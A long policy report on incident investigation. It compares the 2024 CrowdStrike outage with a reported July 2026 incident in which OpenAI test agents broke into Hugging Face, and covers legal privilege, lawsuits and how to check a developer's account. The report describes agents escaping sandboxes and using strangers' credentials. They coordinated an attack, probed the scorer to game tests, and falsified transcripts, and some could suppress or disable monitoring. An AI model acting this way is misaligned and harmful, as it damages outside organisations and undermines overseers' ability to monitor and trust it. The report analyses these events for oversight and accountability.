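Governments could coordinate and pass on information. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) directed people to CrowdStrike's repair instructions and warned that criminals were using the outage as a pretext for phishing. The British government ran its response through COBR, its emergency committee, while many family doctors could not use their patient records system. Neither government could have written the fix, and both relied on CrowdStrike to explain what had gone wrong.

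In September 2024 Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, apologised to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. His explanation largely repeated the one the company had already published. No American agency approves security updates before companies release them, so no regulator was responsible for examining why CrowdStrike's tests had failed.

The Department of Transportation did have authority over airlines, and it investigated how Delta treated its passengers. It closed the case in June 2026, finding that the airline had given prompt refunds and adequate help. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission have asked CrowdStrike for information about the outage and about how it reports revenue. In an AI incident, too, the first formal investigation may concern a hospital or bank that used the model, because regulators already supervise those institutions.

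### Delta and CrowdStrike in court

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, and CrowdStrike sued Delta. As of July 2025, Delta was the only customer to have sued for damages, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Delta mainly argues that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent because testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, accepts that the company caused the crash but denies that it is responsible for Delta's losses.

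In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence. The Reuters report carried in KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* says the ruling lets Delta pursue much of its case, whereas Transportation Today says the judge threw out Delta's most serious allegations. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* helps explain the difference by reporting that she dismissed a fraud claim but that Delta had already withdrawn others, including product liability.

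In June 2026 the courts had still not decided who was to blame, and the two sides had until autumn to finish discovery, in which each can demand the other's documents. Passengers have had less success. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit against CrowdStrike in May 2026, and that a passenger asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case in September.

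In its own analysis, CrowdStrike promises to test every new set of rules, which implies that it had not been doing so. That supports Delta on one point of fact, but it doesn't settle whether the omission was gross negligence or whether Delta would have avoided most of the cost if it had run its systems better. More than two years after the outage, no court has decided either question.

### Where the comparison with a frontier model holds

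The clearest similarity to a frontier AI incident is dependence on one supplier. A fault on less than 1 percent of Windows machines disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and hospitals because so many critical organisations had bought the same product. A similarly wide range of products depends on a few developers' models. Microsoft could estimate the number of affected computers within a day or so, but probably no one could do the same for the services that depend on a particular model, since the developer and its resellers each see only their own accounts.

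Customers don't seem to have moved away from CrowdStrike in large numbers. TNOnline's *CrowdStrike reverte prejuízo, supera projeções e anuncia acordo para aquisição de empresa* reports that the company's revenue rose 28 percent in the year to its latest quarter, which ended in October 2026. CrowdStrike has also agreed to buy Zscaler, another security company, for about $43.9 billion. Officials shouldn't expect a serious failure alone to make customers less dependent on a vendor.

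Diagnosis also depended on the vendor, though less completely than with a frontier model. A Windows machine can save a record of its memory when it crashes, and that record pointed to CrowdStrike's driver. Microsoft published its own analysis of the crash before CrowdStrike published the root cause. Outsiders could work out what had failed, but only CrowdStrike knew why six checks had let the file through. Users of a closed model have nothing as useful as a crash record.

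CrowdStrike also wrote the main account of its own failure. It published a preliminary version after five days and the full analysis after 18 days, about half the time OpenAI took to publish its report on the July attack. CrowdStrike included part of a crash record with an explanation of each step, so a specialist can compare it with a record from another affected machine, but readers can't check the account of its testing this way. CrowdStrike said it had hired two outside security companies to review its code, but it did not name them.

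### Where the comparison fails

The slowest part of the CrowdStrike recovery would be unnecessary for a model that the developer hosts. OpenAI took about a day to return everyone to the earlier GPT-4o, and its customers had nothing to repair. Recovery would be more like CrowdStrike's for a model whose weights are public, or one running on a customer's own computers, because somebody would have to replace each copy.

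Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, had an outage in November 2025 that falls between these two cases. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* explains that a configuration file grew larger than expected, spread across the company's network and caused crashes. The fault was much like CrowdStrike's, but the crashes were on Cloudflare's machines, so its customers had no crashed computers of their own to repair and could only wait.

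A central fix also can't repair damage an agent has already done on someone else's machines. The victim has to clean that up, as Hugging Face did.

Airlines and hospitals with enough staff to go from machine to machine could delete CrowdStrike's faulty file without waiting for the company. Customers of a closed model can't delete the faulty part, but they can disconnect the model, limit what it can reach, or switch to another. Each of these may interrupt their work.

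The largest difference is that an AI model's behaviour is learned. CrowdStrike could identify the missing value, add it, and make the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also checked every other type of rule on every platform and found no other with the wrong number of values. It could therefore say that this particular failure could not recur. OpenAI could not say the same about its agents' willingness to break into other companies, because it has no single place in the weights to correct and no complete search that would show the behaviour had gone.

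The CrowdStrike comparison fits faults in the software around a model better than faults in the model itself. Anthropic's three faults in 2025, for example, were ordinary engineering errors. Responders should find out early which kind of fault they have, because CrowdStrike's method of repair works only for ordinary engineering errors.

### Staged release, refusing updates and fallback suppliers

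**Staged release.** Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own computers, but sent its rule files to every eligible machine at once. It now sends them to a small group first, watches for problems, and then widens the release. If it had started with 1 percent of machines on July 19, and they had crashed at the same rate, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

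Developers should apply the same rule to changes they might not think of as a new model, such as edits to the system prompt, the safety classifiers, or the software that serves the model. The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures both began with a configuration file. A small first release works only if somebody notices the fault before the release expands. A computer crash is obvious within minutes, but the flattery in GPT-4o took a few days to recognise and Claude's faults in 2025 took weeks, so a model may need to stay in the first stage much longer than a security update.

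**Refusing updates.** Before the outage, customers could choose to run the sensor one or two versions behind the latest. This did not protect them on July 19, because the setting did not cover rule files. CrowdStrike has since let customers decide when and where to install rule files too.

Customers who stay on a fixed version of an AI model should ask the developer which parts of the system are fixed. If the developer can still change the system prompt, filters or serving software, the model's behaviour may change anyway. Delaying updates also carries risk. A computer without the latest security rule is open to the attack that rule was meant to detect, and an old model keeps any flaw that the developer has fixed in the new one. A hospital might reasonably wait a week for a new model but accept an urgent safety filter the same day.

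An organisation that uses a model for essential work needs a way to carry on without it for days. The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 kept it off the market for 18 days, longer than CrowdStrike's recovery took. A second developer's model is useful only if staff have already tried it on the same work, since instructions written for one model may work badly with another. The organisation should also get the second model through a different cloud company, because two models bought through the same one could become unavailable together. An Amazon Web Services failure in October 2025 lasted 15 hours, according to Computer Weekly.

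Another supplier's model may share the flaw. Agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both attacked outsiders during AISI's tests, so switching from one to the other would not have been a safe fix. For the most important tasks, the fallback should include people who can do the work without any model, and they need to practise.

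## Liability, legal privilege and the evidence a company creates

When CrowdStrike explained its 2024 outage, it promised to test every new set of rules, and Delta could use that promise against it in court. Any company that investigates its own failure takes the same risk. Its engineers need to write down what went wrong so that they can fix it, but its lawyers know that an opponent may later read what they wrote. Many companies respond by putting lawyers in charge of the investigation, which changes what the investigators write and what a regulator can later obtain.

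### How privilege works

American law offers two main protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a lawyer and a client for the purpose of legal advice. It can extend to a technical consultant if the lawyer needs the consultant's help to give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. An opponent can sometimes overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no other practical way to get the equivalent.

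Neither protection covers the facts themselves. A company can withhold an email in which its lawyer discusses a server log, but it must still hand over the log if a court orders it to.

A company can also lose these protections by sharing a document. Showing privileged advice to any outsider can end the privilege. Work product usually stays protected unless it reaches an opponent. Courts disagree about whether a company that shows a document to a regulator or the police can still withhold it from people who sue it. A company may therefore hesitate to share its analysis even with an agency that is trying to help.

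*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how a hacked company typically runs its investigation through lawyers. It calls an outside law firm, often because its insurer's emergency number leads straight to one. The company, the law firm and a security company then sign a contract stating that the security company works for the lawyers. The security company's investigators report to the law firm, which decides what to pass on. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49 percent of its investigations in 2020. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* advises companies to make privilege a priority from the start of a response.

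### Where courts draw the line

Judges look past the contract to the purpose of the work. According to JD Supra's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info*, the court in the Target case considered whether the company would have investigated and written the report without the prospect of a lawsuit. Federal trial courts decided all four of the best-known cases.

| Case | Facts that decided it | Did the court protect the report? |
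|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | Target ran two investigations, one that the payment card companies required and another to help its lawyers | Yes, for the lawyers' investigation; Target accepted that it had to disclose the other |
| Capital One (2020) | The security company already worked for Capital One on nearly identical terms, and dozens of technical staff received its report | No |
| Clark Hill (2021) | The report included security recommendations and went to IT staff and the FBI; the court thought the company mainly wanted security expertise | No |
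| Rutter's (2021) | The contract suggested that the lawyers did not yet know whether a break-in had happened; investigators worked alongside IT staff and sent their report straight to the company | No |

The Capital One ruling surprised lawyers because the bank's law firm had followed normal practice. In 2019 the bank discovered the theft of about 100 million customers' data and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day. Debevoise directed the security company Mandiant under a three-way contract. But Capital One had been paying Mandiant since 2015 and had originally classed the cost as a "business critical" expense. The court concluded that the bank would have needed much the same report from Mandiant even without the prospect of a lawsuit.

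Other courts have been more willing to protect investigators' work. In 2017 a court protected Mandiant's report on a break-in at Experian, although Mandiant had worked for Experian before. The lawyers received the report first, and the company's response team saw only a redacted version. In 2021 another court protected IBM's work for the hotel company Marriott because lawyers had hired IBM specifically to help them deal with regulators and expected lawsuits.

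Schwarcz and colleagues call the law complex and unpredictable, but sharing a report widely usually weakens the claim to privilege. Companies therefore have a reason to keep the findings from the engineers who most need them. Target's method of running two investigations avoids this problem in principle, but none of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed used it mainly to protect privilege. The lawyers thought it was unnecessary and cost too much.

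### How lawyers change the record

Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, forensic investigators (specialists who reconstruct break-ins), insurers and regulators. They took notes because recording made people uncomfortable, and asked participants to correct a summary of the findings. They found many interviewees through recommendations and insurers' lists of approved law firms, and did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. They acknowledge that the interviews cannot establish how common a practice is. The interviews are good evidence that a practice happens and of the reasons people give for it.

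None of the 23 lawyers encouraged investigators to write a final report in every case, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers wanted a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. When investigators wrote one, the lawyers usually helped to shape it, and one lawyer asked them to leave out adjectives and adverbs. Several lawyers kept security recommendations out of writing because a company that ignored one might later have to explain why to a court.

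Lawyers were least likely to want a report when the company's security had been very poor or a lawsuit seemed likely, so the worst failures may be the least documented. Investigators also complained of delays, and one said that short-lived evidence might disappear before a request for it had gone through the lawyers. When a company hires a new security firm to strengthen a claim of privilege, the firm's staff have to learn the network during the attack.

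How much information regulators got depended on their leverage. One lawyer always cooperated with the Securities and Exchange Commission because clients had to keep dealing with it. Many lawyers thought it wasn't worth complying with requests from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). One said the FTC often asked for anything a company had given to other agencies, which made that lawyer more cautious about what to tell the police. A state insurance regulator usually got what it asked for because it could threaten to revoke a company's licence.

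Most break-ins never lead to a lawsuit, and Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some law firms exaggerate the risk of one because it keeps them in charge. They also found that worries about privilege had little effect on security work before a break-in, even though courts rarely protect records of that work.

A frontier AI developer probably has stronger reasons for caution than the companies in this study. Those companies were victims of someone else's attack, while OpenAI has to explain why its own agents attacked other people.

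### What OpenAI's lawyers may be able to withhold

In its account of the response, OpenAI's technical report on the July attack lists CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel", which supports a claim of privilege. But the introduction says that OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings and help identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. That resembles the ordinary security work that courts declined to protect at Capital One and Clark Hill. Both descriptions could be accurate if CrowdStrike did separate work for the lawyers and the engineers. A judge would probably want to know whether CrowdStrike already worked for OpenAI, who paid it and who received its findings.

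If the claim succeeds, OpenAI may be able to withhold CrowdStrike's drafts, its messages to the lawyers and any opinion on whether OpenAI was careless. Privilege should not cover the agents' transcripts, the network logs or the storage that OpenAI preserved from Artifactory. It probably doesn't cover what on-call staff wrote on June 27, when they advised against stopping the run, unless they were consulting lawyers. It is also unlikely to cover METR and Redwood Research's work, which OpenAI describes separately and which the team intended to publish. A regulator could ask for the longer private report they gave OpenAI, though OpenAI might object that it contains trade secrets.

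California has sued OpenAI in a state court, so the state's privilege rules will apply. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, those rules are more favourable to a company whose communications have both legal and business purposes, because courts look at the dominant purpose of the relationship between lawyer and client. OpenAI may therefore do better on privilege than Capital One did.

The raw records may also help a regulator less than they would after an ordinary data breach. Opponents in a data-breach case rarely have a substantial need for the company's analysis because their own experts can study the same logs. METR's team had to use AI models to read about 1,300 transcripts, and OpenAI has reviewed the records of millions of runs. An agency given all those records without a guide would have a better argument than most for seeing work product too.

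Investigators should ask for records by type and date. If they ask only for "the investigation report", the company may claim privilege or truthfully answer that nobody wrote one. If the company withholds documents, investigators should request a privilege log, which lists each document and the reason for withholding it.

### The lawsuits and investigations

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. At the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation on November 16.

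In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by assuring the public that it tested models securely while failing to follow its own policies. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to the state, the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on these claims.

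The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number alone doesn't show how many of the incidents harmed anyone.

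The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and by refusing to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI might have had good reason to redact the messages, such as privilege, trade secrets or other organisations' confidential information.

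OpenAI says it has been open. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company would continue to share information with Bonta's office. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) quotes the company's list of what it has done, including publishing its technical report and notifying the affected organisations. This response doesn't answer the specific allegation about the subpoenas.

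California is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, but a different way of counting could produce a much larger figure. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is asking for an injunction, a court order that could change how the company tests its models. Either could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

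Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies. She cited concerns that rogue AI agents had apparently gotten into banks, according to a Reuters report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. She did not name the banks or the other companies. Mayes may not bring charges, but even the possibility makes interviews harder, because employees may refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them. They may also need their own lawyers, since the company's lawyers represent the company.

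In September the FTC confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported the same month that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and they take the view that attorney-client privilege does not bind them. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused its users, according to the Associated Press. Those suits concern a different problem, but they give OpenAI's lawyers another reason to worry about what employees write.

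### Does liability make companies more candid?

California is already using OpenAI's own disclosures against it. The Associated Press reports that the state cites an October OpenAI report about agents that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as OpenAI's later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI could give the figure of more than 80 cases only because it had searched its old runs and counted the cases. A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to do such a search.

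Lawyers also have a reasonable defence of privilege. The law firm Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* says that privilege is meant to allow candid legal analysis, not to hide bad facts. A developer deciding whether it has to report an incident needs a lawyer who can ask blunt questions and get honest answers.

But without an investigation backed by law, outsiders might never have learned about the 80 cases. OpenAI released only six reports with its voluntary disclosure framework in September, and it chose which cases to include. Liability for misleading statements also gives a company a reason not to promise more security than it has. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A company that says this in public could hardly object if a court asked what it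 knew beforehand.

There is fairly strong evidence that fear of lawsuits discourages written analysis, though it comes from interviews about ordinary break-ins. It is much less clear that companies would be open without that fear. The risk of lawsuits doesn't always prevent disclosure, since OpenAI published a detailed technical report in August despite it. It makes sense to keep companies liable for harm and for concealing facts, while making it safer for their engineers to write down what went wrong.

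### Protecting analysis and requiring facts

In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before the FAA sees a report. The FAA generally won't penalise someone for an unintentional violation they reported within ten days, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An OpenAI engineer worried about the June 27 alert could have used a similar system. But there are so few frontier developers that removing names would not hide which company a report was about, so an AI version would need legal protection for the people who report and could not rely on anonymity.

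American law also limits the use of accident reports in court. People suing for damages may use the factual reports of the National Transportation Safety Board's investigators, but not the board's own report, which gives its conclusion about the cause. This lets the board say frankly what it thinks went wrong without deciding who pays. The same rule for AI might not have stopped California's suit, because the state is seeking penalties and court-ordered changes, not damages.

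Another existing rule stops plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove a company was at fault. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest extending this rule to what a company does in response to a break-in. But that alone would not protect a report listing repairs the company decided not to make. They therefore propose a new privilege for incident response, which would apply whether or not a lawyer was involved. A company could then share its analysis with its own engineers, insurers and regulators without losing protection.

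They would pair this with a duty to disclose specific forensic facts. The payment card industry similarly requires a certified investigator to examine a card-data breach and share the results with the industry's council. US law on critical infrastructure also lets companies report cyber incidents to the federal government without giving up privilege. Schwarcz and colleagues go further and suggest collecting evidence automatically, separately from the company's own response.

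A privilege for incident response would need limits in an AI case. OpenAI's staff were responding to an incident both on June 27, when they let the run continue, and on July 5, when they took Artifactory offline. If the privilege covered everything they wrote on those days, it could hide the best evidence of whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The law should protect later analysis of such decisions but not the original record of who knew what and when, and what they did.

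The required facts should include the model and checkpoint, the safeguards that were switched off, the times of the main events, the outside systems that agents entered, and the decisions to stop or continue. Developers should have to preserve the underlying records and face penalties for leaving facts out. With this rule, California could have demanded these details for each of the 80 or more cases without asking what OpenAI's lawyers thought of any of them.

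## Checking the developer's published account

There are six main accounts of the July attack, including three by OpenAI and California's complaint. The six disagree about why the agents attacked, who noticed first and whether anyone should have foreseen the attack. Even without the transcripts, an official can learn a good deal about which parts of OpenAI's version to trust by comparing them.

The accounts differ in three ways. In a contradiction, two accounts describe the same fact differently, and at least one of them is wrong. In a difference of later knowledge, one account was written before the evidence was available. In a difference of framing, the accounts accept the same facts but present them in ways that put the blame in different places.

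### What each author could see

| Account | What the author had | What the author could not see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statement, July 21, updated July 28 and 29 | The first findings of its own review | Most of what its review would later find; Hugging Face's systems, except through Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face's timeline, July 27 | Its own logs, and agents' logs from the outside sandbox | OpenAI's message board and full transcripts |
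| OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, August 5 | OpenAI's internal records | The results of an investigation that was still under way |
| OpenAI's technical report, August 26 | Test and training records, staff, and help from Hugging Face | Parts of agents' records that sandbox resets had wiped |
| METR and Redwood's report, August 26 | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | Training, the internal model, and OpenAI's own report |
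| California's complaint, November 16 | Published accounts and, according to the state, a few dozen redacted messages | Transcripts and OpenAI's internal messages |

Almost everything in these accounts comes from two sets of records, OpenAI's and Hugging Face's. METR worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and California relies heavily on what OpenAI has admitted. If OpenAI, METR and California all report the same fact, it may still come only from OpenAI. Agreement between OpenAI and Hugging Face is much better evidence, because each had its own records.

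For most of July, the victim, Hugging Face, had told the public more than the developer, OpenAI, had. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack on July 23, and that OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement when Hugging Face published its 23-page timeline.

### Where the accounts differ

| Question | OpenAI, in order | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood | California | Kind of difference |
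|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack? | July: to get test solutions. August 26: to get solutions, though most agents already had the answer | The customer data they took related to hacking tests | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | OpenAI put growth ahead of safety | Contradiction over the main motive; California's answer is framing |
| How many took part? | July: no number. August 26: a "collective" that ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers | One agent | About 700 | Hundreds | Later knowledge |
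| Which warnings did OpenAI miss? | July: none mentioned. August 5: message boards since May. August 26: late May, June 27 and July 5 | It could not see them | Outside the agreed scope | OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs for weeks | Later knowledge; framing on blame |
| Who noticed first? | July: its own team found the activity "internally". August: it made the link after contacting Hugging Face | Hugging Face did | Outside the agreed scope | OpenAI learned from Hugging Face | Contradiction |
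| Was it foreseeable? | July: "unprecedented". August 26: a "rare and unexpected" combination of events | Unlike anything it had handled before | Outside the agreed scope | "Entirely foreseeable" | Mostly framing |
| Did agents alter their records? | August 26: not the logs that its graders and monitors see | No access to the transcripts | Yes, in at least 96 transcripts | No access to the transcripts | Apparent contradiction, unresolved |

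### Motive and numbers

In July OpenAI said that all the evidence pointed to agents fixated on finding a solution to ExploitGym. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test would be scored. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' test records. Asked for each agent's main motive, it labeled about 60 percent as seeking the scorer and about 30 percent as seeking solutions or records. The team did not have time to check this sorting closely. They also warn that the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might read another's records to learn about the scorer.

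OpenAI's two publications of August 26 suggest different motives for the agents' attacks. The technical report still describes the agents as trying to steal solutions. The blog post adds that most agents already had the correct flag, and that many kept attacking Hugging Face days later because of what they believed about the grader. This supports METR's version, which is more convincing because an agent that already has the answer gains little by stealing it. OpenAI could test that version by having people read a random sample of those 100 transcripts.

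The right fix depends on the answer. If agents attack to get solutions, the developer can block access to the solutions, but that would have done little to stop agents that already had them. Telling the agents exactly how OpenAI would score the test might have prevented more of the attack. They would probably still have cheated, but they could have done it without breaking into another company.

OpenAI writes in the technical report that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". METR found that by July 13 the agents had not discovered a general way to fool the scorer, and OpenAI accepts in its blog post that their efforts did not improve their scores. OpenAI may mean only the break-in, but someone who read only the report would think the agents had achieved their goal.

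The accounts are easier to reconcile on the number of agents. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". Hugging Face could not tell from its logs how many agents were sending the commands. METR's figure of 700 comes from another search by GPT-5.6 Sol, which counted agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly meant to help, such as looking for leaked credentials. Some of the 700 may therefore never have touched Hugging Face's servers. The search could also have missed agents that took part without using the main message board.

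METR's most useful finding for a regulator may be that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. A few unusual agents started the attack, but nearly all the others were willing to follow.

A small discrepancy remains between OpenAI, which says an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, and METR, which says the agent found two. Both describe the same discovery, at about 9:40 that morning. Hugging Face could settle the number from its own records. If METR is wrong, the mistake may have come from the AI agents that did most of its reading.

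### Warnings and who noticed first

OpenAI did not mention any earlier warnings in its July statement. In the August technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the blog post it wrote that they "should have". By writing "should have", OpenAI admitted a mistake rather than just an opportunity to respond earlier.

The blog post also leaves out the June 27 alert that on-call staff let pass. Its 16-entry timeline goes from June 26 straight to July 4. OpenAI disclosed the alert only in the longer document, which fewer people will read. Anyone comparing a company's summary with its full report should look first for events the summary omits.

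The contradiction over who noticed the break-in first is more serious. OpenAI's alert concerned activity separate from the break-in at Hugging Face, and Willison's summary of the Black Hat talk confirms that OpenAI learned of its responsibility only by contacting Hugging Face. But on July 21, directly after describing agents breaking into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Most readers would conclude that OpenAI had detected the break-in.

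The California Attorney General's Office makes the opposite error, writing that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. According to OpenAI's August account, its responders had begun stopping runs on July 19, the day before that conversation. Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving before it knew whom they had attacked.

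Reuters reported in July that OpenAI took several days to connect its agents to the attack. OpenAI responded that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI then confirmed the delay in its August report, along with the July 11 to 13 dates Reuters had given. Officials should give little weight to a denial that does not say which fact is wrong.

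### Was the attack foreseeable?

OpenAI and California mostly agree on what happened but disagree about what to call it. The press added a third description, that the model went "rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes this description to OpenAI, but the company's July 21 statement does not use the word. California objects to the word because it makes the models sound responsible for OpenAI's own decisions.

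The best evidence for California's side is in OpenAI's own report. On May 26, agents in a training run found six exposed Hugging Face access tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. They also set up a small program there to relay their internet traffic. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July attack, but its agents were already using strangers' credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

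Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack depends on when its staff learned about those tokens. The team that saw unauthorised internet access in late May may not have known about them. Internal messages would help answer this, but California says it has received only messages to outsiders. It also depends on what "foreseeable" means. By July 5 it was clear that agents would try to escape their sandbox, but less clear that hundreds of them would cooperate in an attack on another company.

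### Altered records and careful wording

METR and OpenAI also appear to disagree about whether the agents tampered with their records. METR's team found falsified commands in at least 96 transcripts. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both could be right if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the transcripts it gave METR, but neither has explained the discrepancy.

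An official should ask OpenAI which record its monitors read, and whether the 96 altered entries appear in it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing dangerous activity depends on the answer, because a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing is wrong if agents can change what the monitors read.

A true statement can also omit what readers most want to know. On July 28 OpenAI said that no models planned for upcoming release had been "involved in exploiting Hugging Face". In August it disclosed that the model behind the July 19 takeover of Artifactory came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release. The July statement was accurate because it covered only Hugging Face. The terms METR worked under also kept it from checking whether the internal model might feed into products indirectly, for example by generating training data for other models.

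### When an official inquiry corrected Microsoft

In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof that they were allowed to open an account. State Department staff noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft.

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft published what it called the results of its investigation. It said a system crash in 2021 had probably left the key in a crash record, which staff had moved to a less protected network. The hackers could then have taken the key through an engineer's account. The explanation was detailed and plausible, but Microsoft said it no longer had logs to prove the theft, and outsiders had no way to test the explanation.

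The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 to review major cyber incidents, tested Microsoft's account. Its members came from government and industry. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Board reported that Microsoft had found no crash record containing the key and still did not know how the hackers had got it. Microsoft admitted to the Board in November 2023 that its post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 12, 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked whether it would. The Board also concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

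The Board could not issue subpoenas and relied on Microsoft's cooperation, much as METR relied on OpenAI's. But it could choose its own questions, keep asking them for months and publish the answers without Microsoft's approval. It could also compare Microsoft's account with those of the agencies whose email the hackers had read.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. The Board never finished its review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. By the end of 2025 the department had not appointed new members, and no other body had taken over the work. The United States therefore entered 2026 without the body best suited to checking OpenAI's account of the July attack.

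Hugging Face handled its own errors better than Microsoft had. It corrected the stated length of the campaign and, according to Dubach, its description of the stolen datasets. On July 30 it also corrected its account of the outside sandbox, explaining that an unknown third party had set it up and that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part. OpenAI added dated updates to its July 21 statement but left the sentences about motive and detection unchanged.

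### How air-accident investigators use the manufacturer

The NTSB, which investigates air accidents in the US, has a procedure for working with companies that know more than it does. It has only about 400 staff and can't keep an expert on every aircraft, so it makes the manufacturer, the airline and others "parties" to the investigation.

1. The NTSB decides who can be a party. The Federal Aviation Administration takes part by law, and other organisations must offer technical knowledge that the investigation needs. They cannot send lawyers or insurers.
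2. NTSB staff divide the work among groups, such as one for engines and one for flight recorders. An NTSB specialist leads each group, and the parties' engineers work under that person.
3. Each group agrees on the facts it has found. The parties see the evidence as it comes in, but they may not release it without the NTSB's permission.
4. The parties can submit their own conclusions. NTSB staff then write the analysis without them, and the Board's members vote on the final report, normally in public.

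OpenAI could have supplied researchers, transcripts and computing power on these terms.

The party system has known weaknesses. RAND, a research organisation, warned in *Safety in the Skies* (2000) that companies helping to find the cause of an accident are often the ones that victims will sue. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, Boeing took almost three years to give investigators a 1980 study of overheating fuel tanks on a military version of the same aircraft. In 2024 the NTSB restricted Boeing's access to information about a panel that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines jet, because Boeing had discussed the investigation with reporters. Investigators also wanted the factory's record of who had removed the panel, but Boeing had never made one. Final reports often take more than a year, and nobody has to follow the NTSB's recommendations.

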